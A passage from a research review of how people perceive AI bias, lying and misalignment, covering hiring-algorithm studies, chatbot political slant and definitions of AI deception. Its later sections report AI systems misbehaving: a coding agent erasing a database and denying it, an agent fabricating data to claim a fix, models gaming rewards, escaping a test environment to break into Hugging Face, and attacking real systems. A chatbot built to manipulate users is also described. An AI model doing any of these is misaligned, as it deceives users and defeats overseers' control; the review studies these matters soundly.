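*Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) also found, across seven studies, that people expect algorithms to discriminate less than humans, but it traces this to beliefs that algorithms are more accurate and less emotional. People who thought an evaluator might discriminate against them were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them. Jago and Laurin also studied whether information about training could correct these beliefs, since an algorithm that learns from prejudiced managers can repeat their decisions without any emotion. Many people may already have some idea of this. When Bigman and colleagues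 asked 183 people about a hiring algorithm that discriminated, they agreed about equally that it had learned to mimic earlier decisions, that it followed its programmers' beliefs and that it made independent decisions.

Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, tested whether women's interest in being evaluated by an algorithm depends on the gender of the human alternative. In the first study, unemployed Americans chose whether an algorithm or a research assistant would rate their chances of finding work, and they could earn 50 cents if they were rated above another participant. Among the 76 women, 66% chose the algorithm if the assistant was a man and 39% if the assistant was a woman. In the second study, which asked people to imagine applying for their dream job, the figures were 46% and 25%. The third study concerned a new role within the same company and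 measured preference for the algorithm on a seven-point scale, with higher scores meaning a stronger preference. Women averaged 3.5 if the human resources manager was a man and 3.0 if the manager was a woman.

The pattern may not be specific to women. The 579 men among the three studies' 1,107 participants also chose the algorithm somewhat more often when the human was a woman. This effect was smaller than the women's in every study and not statistically significant, but the gap between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The evidence that perceived objectivity drives women's choices is also weak. Women rated the algorithm as slightly more objective than a male manager and slightly less objective than a female one, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Both sexes also tended to prefer a human, and only 33% of participants in the second study chose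 the algorithm.

A woman who expects prejudice from a male manager may still choose the algorithm after hearing that it is biased. Like the job applicant who thought a screening program was less biased than a manager, she may think the algorithm is less biased than he is.

Some disagreements about AI bias come from differing beliefs about society. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) examined opinions of affirmative algorithms, which favour marginalised groups. Liberals and racial minorities rated them as positively as fair algorithms, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as negatively as discriminatory ones. Views differed partly because people disagreed about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Two people could therefore have the same understanding of how an algorithm works and still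 disagree about whether it is biased.

People also judge bias partly by results. In an experiment on police decisions, *Artificial fairness?* found no overall difference in perceived bias between algorithmic and human decisions. But participants rated decisions that had turned out well as less biased, by about 0.28 standard deviations. A police force whose software happens to make a few successful predictions might therefore find it easier to dismiss a claim of bias.

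Users may not notice bias even when they see its effects. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, people edited a biased hiring system's scores much as they would edit those of a system that made random errors. They corrected some of the damage without recognising the pattern. An audit of hundreds of decisions can find a pattern that someone reviewing one application at a time would miss.

### The outrage deficit

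Bigman and colleagues studied how people react when they know that women have been treated unfairly. In eight studies, participants read about hiring discrimination, in most cases at a fictional company called AeonTech. AeonTech hired almost no women as software engineers because the first stage of its selection process rated women lower than men. The researchers randomly varied whether a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm gave the ratings. The table shows average answers, on scales from 0 to 100, for five of the studies, each with 211 to 770 people in the analysis.

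| Judgement | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The screener discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| The screener was objective | 51 | 25 |
| The screener was motivated by prejudice | 54 | 72 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company before learning of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 65 | 60 |
| Negative view of a company that discriminated | 54 | 60 |
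| Positive view of a company that hired many women | 42 | 51 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

Most participants accepted that the algorithm had discriminated, as the description said it had. Judgments of algorithms and people differed more on motives, with effect sizes of 0.69 for prejudice and 1.04 for objectivity, compared with 0.41 for perceived discrimination. Participants were also less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, with a gap of 0.42. Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit.

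They repeated the comparison in five further experiments on race, age and gender and found effects between 0.26 and 0.80. The largest effect came from a sample of only 122 people. The smallest is probably the best guide to the general public, because it came from 1,503 people in Britain who roughly resembled the population. With an effect of 0.26, a randomly chosen participant who had read about a human would be more outraged than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

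In two of the eight studies, the researchers recruited more people after first finding no significant gap in outrage. This raises the risk of a false positive, but the repeated experiments make chance an unlikely explanation for the overall result.

### Does perceived prejudice explain the deficit?

Bigman and colleagues argue that people feel less outrage at an algorithm than at a person because they attribute less prejudice to it. In a mediation analysis, the difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. But as in the ultimatum game, the researchers had randomly assigned only whether the decision-maker was labelled an algorithm or a person, not how prejudiced participants believed it to be. Two later studies therefore tried to change how prejudiced the algorithm seemed.

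In the first study, 783 people in the United States and Canada read about discrimination by either a person or an algorithm. Some also learned who had made the algorithm. One version described a company founded and run by men, where 95% of programmers were male, men earned more and women faced a hostile workplace. Another described a company founded and run by women, with equal pay and equal numbers of male and female programmers. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 for the sexist company's algorithm and 4.96 for the egalitarian company's. It averaged 5.52 when participants were told nothing about the programmers and 5.85 when a person had discriminated.

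The makers' reputation therefore mattered more than whether a person or an algorithm had discriminated. Participants may have thought that sexist programmers build sexist software, or they may just have been angry at the company for how it treated its own staff. Only the first explanation supports the idea that people are outraged when they see an algorithm as prejudiced.

The other study avoided this problem by leaving out the programmers. Some of its 737 participants read that the algorithm was like a human with its own tastes, and others read that it was a tool that performs calculations. The first group attributed more prejudice to the algorithm (60 out of 100, compared with 46), but both groups reported the same outrage (52). Bigman and colleagues suggest that a human-like algorithm seems more prejudiced but is also easier to forgive, so the two effects cancel out. Alternatively, perceived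 prejudice may matter less than the mediation analysis implies. The outrage deficit is well supported, but its cause is less certain.

Ignorance about AI does not seem to explain the deficit either. The researchers analysed survey answers from 155 technology workers at five Norwegian companies. Outrage at bias averaged 6.16 out of 7 when it came from an algorithm and 6.60 when it came from a person. Workers who said they knew little about AI showed no gap, while those who rated their knowledge well above average showed a gap of about 0.9 points. The workers rated their own knowledge relative to other Norwegians, and the researchers had not preregistered the study. Still, the results give little reason to expect that teaching people about AI will make them angrier about its bias. The workers also gave similar answers for both cases on practical questions, such as whether the company should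 apologise, conduct an internal audit or try to hire more women.

Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than a person, had helped them hire many women. This fits the idea that people give less praise for a good result if they see no good motive behind it. However, participants read that the screener rated women more positively than men, and some may have seen this as discrimination against men. Participants also viewed the company more negatively if it had used an algorithm (28 out of 100) than if it had used a person (20). Their reactions may therefore partly reflect disagreement about algorithms that favor women.

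### Who people hold responsible

People may be less outraged at an algorithm's decision but just as outraged at the company that used it. Before participants learned about the discrimination, they were already more outraged at AeonTech if it screened applicants with an algorithm rather than a person. Learning about the discrimination raised their outrage by 41 points if an algorithm had done the screening and 49 points if a person had. Afterwards, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

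The finding on legal liability is narrow. All 225 participants were men, and they were asked whether AeonTech was liable for intentional discrimination, which requires prejudiced intent. Someone who thinks the algorithm had no such intent could answer no and still want the company to compensate the women it rejected.

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when it came from outside. Public bodies may therefore be able to avoid some responsibility for discrimination by buying algorithms instead of developing them.

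*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) likewise found that people blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the harm was discriminatory, but did not react the same way to the system. People can think an algorithm has no prejudice and still hold its owners responsible for what it does. The paper warns, however, that weak reactions to the algorithm may help make harmful stereotypes seem normal.

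### When people judge algorithms more harshly

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes one study in which people accepted discriminatory outcomes more readily from algorithms than from humans. However, the review also describes evidence that people think humans are fairer at tasks that need human skills.

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, had 179 Americans evaluate predictions about ten loan applicants. The predictions supposedly came from either a credit analyst or a statistical model. After each one, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid the loan. Every version contained four errors, each a prediction that a reliable borrower would fail to repay. The errors were split evenly between women and men in the unbiased versions, but all four concerned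 women in the biased versions.

In one study, participants rated a model as less fair than an analyst who had made identical predictions, with an effect size of 0.33. The ratings were similar until the first error. If that error was biased, the model's fairness rating fell further than the analyst's. If it was unbiased, the difference was not significant. Overall, participants rated a biased analyst about as well as an unbiased model, and two people who had seen the biased analyst described them as fair. However, the four groups, with only about 45 people each, were too small to show reliably that bias widened the gap.

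The conflict with Bonezzi and Ostinelli may come from differences in what participants knew. An unequal outcome alone can have an innocent explanation, and people who believe that algorithms treat everyone the same way may assume that it does. In the loan experiment, participants saw that the women had repaid, so the predictions were clearly wrong. Seeing clear mistakes can also cause algorithm aversion. The conflict with the outrage deficit may be smaller, because calling a prediction unfair is different from being angry about it. For example, a faulty scale is unfair to customers, but most people would be angrier at a shopkeeper who cheated them on purpose.

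Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes nine experiments by Carey Morewedge, Begüm Çeliktutan and Romain Cadario with more than 6,000 participants. In one, people rated Airbnb listings whose hosts had names that sounded African American or white. They then learned how a host's race can bias such ratings and judged whether bias had influenced a set of ratings. These were the participants' own ratings, but some participants saw them presented as an algorithm's or another person's.

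People saw more bias in the ratings when they thought an algorithm had produced them than when they knew the ratings were their own. They were also more likely to correct the algorithm's ratings. They saw just as much bias in ratings they attributed to other people, so this doesn't mean they were especially suspicious of algorithms. Morewedge explains that people can look back on their own thoughts and find no prejudice, but can judge others only by results.

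The experiments are evidence against a general tendency to see less bias in algorithms than in humans. Participants may not have shown this tendency because the researchers had just told them how race affects ratings, which gave them a reason to doubt that everyone had been treated alike.

### Political slant

Users can judge a chatbot's political slant for themselves by reading its answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics such as the death penalty and school vouchers. They then showed pairs of answers, without naming the models, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

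Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, for 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which they rated as the most neutral. They rated models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, as the second most left-leaning. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a repeat of the study with models released by late summer 2025, in which people thought xAI's Grok leaned furthest left. Musk has vowed to make Grok politically neutral and is well known for attacking "woke" AI. Participants didn't know which company's model had written each answer, so they were probably reacting to the text and not to the company's reputation.

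These ratings measure perceived slant, and the researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they were not assessing companies' motives. How a model is prompted can also change how slanted it looks. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeated a Washington Post test of GPT-5.5 in which the newspaper reported that the model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. That share fell to 62% without the test's 30-word limit and to 34% without any of its standing instructions. Someone who has seen only the 80% figure may therefore get a more balanced answer than they expected and conclude that the accusation of bias was false.

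Users can call one chatbot biased and still think a neutral one is possible, because they may see the slant as a fault in that product. The slant study offers some support for the belief that a neutral chatbot is possible. People rated some models as much more neutral than others, and instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant they saw, particularly among Republicans. The neutral answers tended to present arguments from both sides and to use words such as "balance" and "complex". Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted, and one American interviewee wished for a fully unbiased app. None of these studies measured whether people think neutral AI is attainable, so it is an inference that users see slant as a fault in one product.

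Hall is more sceptical, arguing that contested political questions have no correct answer to measure neutrality against. An answer can also seem balanced and still be bad. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Harrison adds that a neutral answer may favour the status quo, which is itself a kind of slant. A user who switches from a slanted chatbot to a more balanced one may get better answers, but those answers still depend on choices about values.

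### From hiring programs to chatbots

The hiring studies apply most directly when an employer uses a language model to screen applications. They are a weaker guide to how people react when a chatbot gives a slanted answer. Bonezzi and Ostinelli, Jago and Laurin, and Bigman and colleagues asked participants to judge decisions rather than conversations, and all published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

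The belief that AI treats everyone the same probably fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot adapts to what each person has said and may give two people different answers to the same question. People who notice this may be less inclined to assume that a chatbot follows one rule for everyone, but users who see only their own conversations have little chance to notice.

Chatbots also have famous makers, unlike the algorithms in most of the hiring experiments. If the reputation of a program's makers affects outrage as strongly as it did in the study of sexist programmers, people who distrust OpenAI or Elon Musk may quickly see a slanted answer as deliberate, while people who like the company may see it as a technical mistake. A chatbot's friendly manner could lead people to attribute more motive to it without making them angrier, as human-like descriptions did for the hiring algorithm.

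People affected by bias may also react differently from observers. In the British experiment, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, but the reduction among women was smaller and not quite statistically significant. However, *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that even people from groups protected by discrimination law may sometimes not respond negatively to a discriminatory algorithm. Users who see a political slant against their own side may be angrier than observers of a hiring case, but the evidence is too mixed to be sure.

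An experiment could show people the same slanted voter guide and attribute it at random to a newspaper editor or a chatbot. Researchers would need to ask separately whether readers thought the guide was biased, whether they thought anyone had intended the bias, and how angry they were. People might see just as much slant in the chatbot's guide but be less angry about it, and a single question about trust would not measure that difference.

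## How people react to claims that AI lies

Many people accept that chatbots give false answers but object to calling those answers lies. They reason that lying requires an intention to deceive and that a machine has no intentions, so its false statements must be errors. One forum contributor used this reasoning to argue that a language model "can't lie".

This conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. The premises rule out a lie, but a misleading output can be neither a lie nor an error. Suppose a manufacturer programs a slot machine to show more near misses than chance would produce, because near misses keep people playing. The near misses mislead players, even though the machine has no intentions and is working as designed.

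Studies of how people judge machines suggest that most people believe lying requires intent, but whether they think a machine has intent depends on the machine.

### A robot at the reception desk

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people apply the word "lie" to machines. 333 people in the United States read about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken knows that the manager does not want visitors that afternoon and thinks she is in her office, but he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel.

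Kneer randomly varied two features of the story. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced AI robot able to make its own decisions. The manager was either in her office or had just gone out without Ken knowing, in which case Ken's statement was true by accident. The table shows how many participants said that Ken lied and how many said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. The figures for intention are calculated from the coefficients Kneer published.

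| Judgement | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lied, when the statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| Lied, when it was true by accident | 75% | 64% |
| Intended to deceive, when the statement was false | 83% | 85% |
| Intended to deceive, when it was true by accident | 97% | 78% |

When the statement was false, participants were as likely to say the robot had lied as to say the human had. When it was true by accident, the two rates differed by 11 points, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

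These answers broadly support the premise that lying requires an intention. Most participants said Ken had lied even when the statement was true, although fewer than 20% thought Ken had deceived the guest. They seem to have judged the attempt more than its result. But slightly more people called the false statement a lie than said Ken intended to deceive, so a few may use "lie" for anything a speaker knows to be false.

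The experiment is weaker evidence against the premise that machines have no intentions. The story stated what Ken knew and thought and gave a reason for the false statement, so participants did not have to decide whether a real machine could have such thoughts. The results therefore show that people don't reserve the word "lie" for humans, but not that they think ChatGPT lies.

Participants blamed the robot and the human equally, whereas people in the hiring studies were less outraged at an algorithm than at a person. The story's wording might also explain this difference, since people in the hiring studies mostly had to guess at the algorithm's motives.

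### Deception without a false statement

People can call a robot deceptive without thinking the robot intended anything. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a study led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University, in which 498 people each read about one of three robots. A care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. A cleaning robot filmed a visitor who did not know it was recording. A shop robot complained of pain while moving furniture, which led a person to ask for someone else to replace it.

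Participants disapproved of the cleaning robot the most, and most thought nothing could justify the secret filming. They approved of the care robot the most, because its false statement spared the patient pain. They thought the care robot and the shop robot were both moderately deceptive, but they disapproved of the shop robot more. About half of those who read about the shop robot called its behaviour unjustifiable.

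In one study, a cleaning robot misled a visitor through a design that hid what it could do. Participants tended to blame the robot's developers or owners for such deception. So someone who is sure that machines have no intentions can still take a claim of deception seriously by attributing the intention to the people behind the machine.

The three stories differed in more than the type of deception. Secret filming also invades people's privacy, so it is unclear how much of the disapproval was about hiding an ability. The study did not cover sandbagging, in which AI models hide their abilities from safety testers.

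### How users explain ChatGPT's misleading answers

Users of a real chatbot have to decide for themselves whether it has intentions. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had received answers from ChatGPT that they considered deceptive. The researchers used "deceptive" to mean any false, inaccurate or misleading output.

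Participants were given a list of kinds of deceptive answer and chose the ones they had noticed. They chose oversimplified answers (54%), outdated information (47%), factual inaccuracies (40%), misleading implications (27%) and fabricated stories (16%). Few people would call an outdated answer a lie, so these figures measure which flaws users noticed rather than how often they felt lied to. Some flaws are also easier to notice than others. A marketing manager who asked for leading thinkers in the industry got a list that mixed real people with invented ones, and several users said that partly correct answers were especially hard to check.

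The researchers interviewed 12 of these people in early 2024. Nine said that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, because it lacks consciousness. An engineer at a robotics company said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." But three interviewees, including two of those nine, thought that ChatGPT seemed to aim for answers that sound right, whether or not they are. This is close to the functional sense of deception, because it describes a system that misleads people in a consistent direction, even without conscious intent.

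Most participants held someone or something responsible for misleading answers. In the survey, half named ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21% named ChatGPT itself and 10% named users. In the interviews, eight people named the developers, five named the company running the service and only one held ChatGPT solely responsible.

After receiving misleading answers, 54% of those surveyed kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Four interviewees came to trust the chatbot less, three who came to see its advantages trusted it more, and several others changed their view little. Three of the four who lost trust had said that ChatGPT does not deceive on purpose, so people can evidently rely on a chatbot less even when they don't blame it morally.

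Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who had already noticed deceptive answers, so the study cannot show how common such experiences are. They also conducted the interviews when people used ChatGPT mostly to answer questions and write text. When an AI system gives a false report about its own work, users may find it harder to attribute the error to the system's ignorance.

### One false denial and two definitions

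*Would AI Lie to You?*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how a coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself) from the company Replit erased a live database during a test project and then denied doing so.

The computer scientist James Hendler told the magazine that an AI system cannot lie, because lying means intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it, and an AI system has no intentions. On this view, any desires or intentions come from the people who build and instruct the system.

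Many alignment researchers use a definition that doesn't mention intentions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, base theirs on research into animal signals. On their definition, an AI system deceives someone if three conditions hold:

- Its output leads the person to a belief that differs from the system's own.
- The person acts reasonably on that belief.
- The action benefits the system, or could do so.

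A benefit here is anything that serves the system's objective, such as a higher score or a finished task. For example, if a user believed the Replit agent's denial and let it continue, the agent could still complete its task.

Both sides could agree that the agent erased the database, that its denial was false and that the denial could mislead a user. To that extent, they disagree only about what to call the denial, which Hendler's definition would not count as a lie but Chen and colleagues might call deception.

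A single false denial does not establish deception under the functional definition either, because it could be a random error. Chen and colleagues look for a false signal that becomes more likely when it benefits the system, recurs in similar situations and changes what people believe and do. Engineers could test for this by repeating the task. Suppose the agent damages files in 200 trial runs. In 100 of them, an honest report would end the task, and the agent denies the damage 60 times. In the other 100, an honest report would have no downside for the agent, and it denies the damage 5 times. Random error would be very unlikely to produce such a difference.

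Someone could accept this result and still refuse to call the denials lies, but they could no longer dismiss them as random errors, because that is a claim about how the agent behaves. The distinction between error and deception also affects what engineers should do. For ordinary false outputs, Chen and colleagues recommend better data and calibration (matching a model's confidence to its accuracy), while for deception they recommend tests designed to expose strategic behaviour.

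Their definition still refers to a mental state, the system's own belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI models, addresses this by treating a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) similarly distinguishes lying from other false output by whether the model knows the true answer and has an incentive to give a false one. If a model answers a question correctly when nothing is at stake but falsely when that helps it reach a goal, ignorance is a poor explanation for the false answer.

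Alignment researchers also disagree about whether lying or deception requires intent. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends others to accept. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) calls deception a "deliberate attempt". By contrast, *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the system and would serve the system's instructions if someone believed it. A reader who sees only a headline that an AI "lied" cannot tell which definition the researchers used.

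### When a chatbot "admits" to lying

Some users treat a chatbot's own words as proof that it lied. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, describes two cases that users posted on X. In one, a coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and made up data that supported the claim. When its angry user confronted it, it replied, "I didn't think of it as lying when I did it," and added that it had been rushing so that the user would stop being angry.

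In the other case, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user for months that human staff were reviewing the user's suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. The user later wrote that Grok had "admitted" to lying the whole time.

An AI's admission that it lied is weak evidence of why it made the earlier statements. A language model generates a reply that fits the conversation, and an apology fits an angry accusation. Natalie Bidnick Andreas, an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told Communications of the ACM that apparent deception is often just a model producing a response that "sounds appropriate based on the prompt". The same is true of apparent confessions. Training on human ratings can strengthen this tendency, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them.

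The model also usually has no record of why it produced an earlier answer. It generates an explanation from the conversation, much as a stranger reading it could guess at a motive. CofounderGPT's remark about the user's anger is a plausible guess, since the anger was visible in the messages.

The strength of a confession as evidence of deception depends on how often a model also confesses when it has not deceived anyone. Suppose an accused model confesses in 90% of conversations in which it deceived the user and in 60% of those in which it only made a mistake. If the two kinds of conversation are equally common, a confession raises the probability of deception only from 50% to 60%. Researchers could measure the rate of false confessions by accusing a model of lying after it has given correct answers. A denial is also weak evidence, because the model generates it the same way it generates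 a confession.

The rest of the conversation can be much better evidence than the confession. Grok had given the user ticket numbers, waiting times and details of a review process that did not exist. Anyone who knows how Grokipedia works can check these claims directly. They show that Grok repeatedly misled the user, but not whether it did so to serve some goal.

Some models also generate reasoning text before they answer. When a user asked Google's Gemini how it knew certain personal information, it wrote in this text that it could not "divulge the source of my knowledge". Such text is stronger evidence than a later confession because it can influence the answer. But Chen and colleagues are uncertain whether reasoning text reveals a genuine intention.

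The news report was about *Scheming in the wild*, a paper in which Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 conversations shared on X and identified 698 incidents. Common Dreams calls these incidents of "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing goals that conflict with what developers or users want. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, so the total is not a count of lies. Some of their evidence came from screenshots, which people can edit, and some from links to the original conversations, which they consider impossible to fake.

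The Grok user rejected the idea that the false statements were an error: "It wasn't just a misunderstanding or a glitch. He's clearly programmed like that." The user called Grok "he" and thought it had misled people on purpose, but also blamed its programming. This user took the programming as evidence that somebody had wanted the deception, while some people excuse a chatbot because it is a program.

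### Sensing that a chatbot has an agenda

A chatbot can also mislead people by hiding what it is trying to achieve, even if everything it tells them is true. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for about a month with Day, a companion chatbot they had built. Participants knew that Day was an AI imitating a person, but not that it was following conversational strategies. In some weeks, the researchers instructed it to keep exploring a topic even if the participant tried to change the subject, and in others to get bored and move on. Day also had individual goals for each participant, such as exploring the roots of one person's guilt.

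Before learning about the strategies, 11 of the 22 participants felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. But participants could sense an agenda without identifying it correctly. One thought that Day had learned to avoid deep conversations with them, but at the time it was instructed to avoid depth with everyone.

The researchers then showed participants Day's profile of them, its goals, and its strategies. One participant concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another thought the strategies did not matter, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Participants continued to say that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on", but this may be a convenient way of speaking, so it does not show that they thought Day had a mind.

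Like the shop robot that complained of pain, Day presented itself as more human than it was. The researchers had instructed it to do this, so some of its statements were plainly false. When a participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it was not an AI. Five participants objected to its claims about physical activities such as making coffee, and one called its claim to have eaten lunch "lying".

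The participants were 24 years old on average, and the researchers found them through personal contacts, so the share who sensed an agenda may be different among chatbot users in general.

### Can users detect a harmful aim?

Day's agenda was mostly harmless, and its constant questions made the agenda easier to notice. In October 2026, Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested a chatbot that was instructed to hide its harmful aim (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*). For example, if someone asked about managing money, the chatbot might steer them towards risky decisions.

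The 488 participants rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a chatbot. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that warned them after the chatbot's third reply that it might be manipulative. DISARM then labelled manipulative replies and let users see which tactic the chatbot was using and what hidden aim it might serve.

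Participants' belief in the statement the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points without the warnings, from about 37 to 53, but by only 3.3 points with them. Unwarned participants also mostly trusted the chatbot's intentions, rating them 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.5 among warned participants. The unwarned participants rated its advice as somewhat biased (4.3 out of 7), so some may have noticed that it was one-sided without suspecting a harmful aim.

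This is good evidence that many users do not detect a subtle hidden aim on their own. It is less clear whether the warnings taught them to detect one, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. If Smith and colleagues had also put warnings on an honest chatbot, they could have tested whether users learned to recognise manipulation or just distrusted any chatbot with a warning label.

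Even participants who had been warned challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed the content of its advice in 28.4% and did not resist in 40.5%. Questioning the chatbot might not have revealed much anyway, because it was instructed to back off when a user resisted.

People who are looking for manipulation also find it hard to recognise. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier did little better than chance at matching their labels. DISARM could label replies in the experiment only because it had access to the chatbot's plan, which an ordinary user would not have.

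In interviews about an early version of the chatbot, the 12 participants often recognised the manipulation unaided because it was so obvious, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. Users who believe AI has no motives may be less likely to look for a hidden aim, but the experiment measured trust in AI rather than this belief.

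## How people react to claims that AI is misaligned

Researchers gave the chatbot in the DISARM experiment a harmful aim. Claims that AI is misaligned can be harder to believe, because they often concern aims that nobody chose. Ordinary training to maximize a score can produce misalignment, which doesn't require anger, malice or consciousness. Many people may still imagine a machine that has turned against its makers when they hear that a system is pursuing something its developers didn't intend.

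### How training on a score can go wrong

According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that raised their test scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking as part of the explanation. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend.

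Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another, simpler case that OpenAI's investigation found in its training. An agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task.

In a simplified example, an agent earns a point whenever its program passes an automated test. At first it copies the original in 1 of every 100 attempts and does the work itself in the rest. Copying always passes the test, while honest work passes 10% of the time. If each round of training makes a method more or less common in proportion to the points it earned per attempt, the odds of copying rise tenfold every round.

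| Share of all attempts | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies the original | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Program passes the test | 11% | 18% | 55% | 92% |
| Agent passes by doing the work | 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Copying earned more points, so training made it more common. Developers who looked only at the pass rate would see rapid improvement, although the agent had almost stopped doing the task. Real training is less tidy than this, but the agent's feelings don't enter into the calculation.

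Agents can also learn something more general than one trick. During one of OpenAI's training runs, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the intended tools were missing or broken. An agent that looks for a new way to score whenever the old one fails is pursuing the score in the same sense that a chess program pursues checkmate.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training on tasks gives models goals at several levels. A model comes to "want" to succeed at its current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general. The essay puts "want" in quotation marks. Its argument works without them only if a want doesn't have to be a feeling.

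### Where objectivity beliefs block the argument

As with the chess program, we can predict what the agent in the copying example will do next without settling whether it has wants. Many people think of wanting as something one feels, so someone could accept every step of the example and still object that the agent has no wants. A developer who concluded from this objection that the agent was safe would be confusing a question about the agent's mind with one about its behaviour.

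Some people may expect a logical machine to reach the right conclusion. Logic can help an agent work out which action will earn the most points, but it can't make those points a good measure of what the developers wanted. If only the test score counts, copying answers is the logical choice, and an agent that reasons better may find a security flaw to exploit sooner. A very capable system might also understand what its developers meant and still not act on it, just as a student who cheats in an exam usually knows that the teacher wanted her to learn the subject.

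People who object that AI only follows its program are right that the computer executes its code exactly. But the developers' code only trains and runs the network, and no line of it tells the agent to copy the answer. The 42% of Americans who agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do may be thinking of ordinary software, in which a programmer writes each rule.

A system can follow its instructions and still be misaligned. In several incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were trying to solve the exercise they had been given, though they sometimes tried to stop the task altogether. Anthropic still called the attacks misaligned, because nobody had wanted the models to solve the exercise that way.

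Belief in AI's accuracy can cause a different problem, because people who trust a system for its high score may see no reason to ask how it got that score. In the copying example, the agent's 92% pass rate is the evidence that it is good at its job, but it is also a result of the misalignment. The belief that AI is impartial matters less here, since an agent can copy an answer without favouring anyone.

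No study seems to have measured whether people believe AI is objective and then tested how the same people react to a report of misalignment. The idea that this belief keeps people from accepting such reports is therefore inferred from research on bias and lying, where the findings are mixed. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, but some ChatGPT users who said that it didn't deceive on purpose still came to trust it less. So people who deny that a machine has motives don't always dismiss warnings about it.

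### Doubts about artificial tests

Some doubts about misalignment don't come from a belief that AI is objective. Much of the early evidence came from scenarios that researchers had made up. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models in such scenarios sometimes took harmful actions, like leaking sensitive information to competitors, but that it had seen no evidence of this in real deployments. A sceptic could reasonably argue that a model placed in a contrived story may just act it out.

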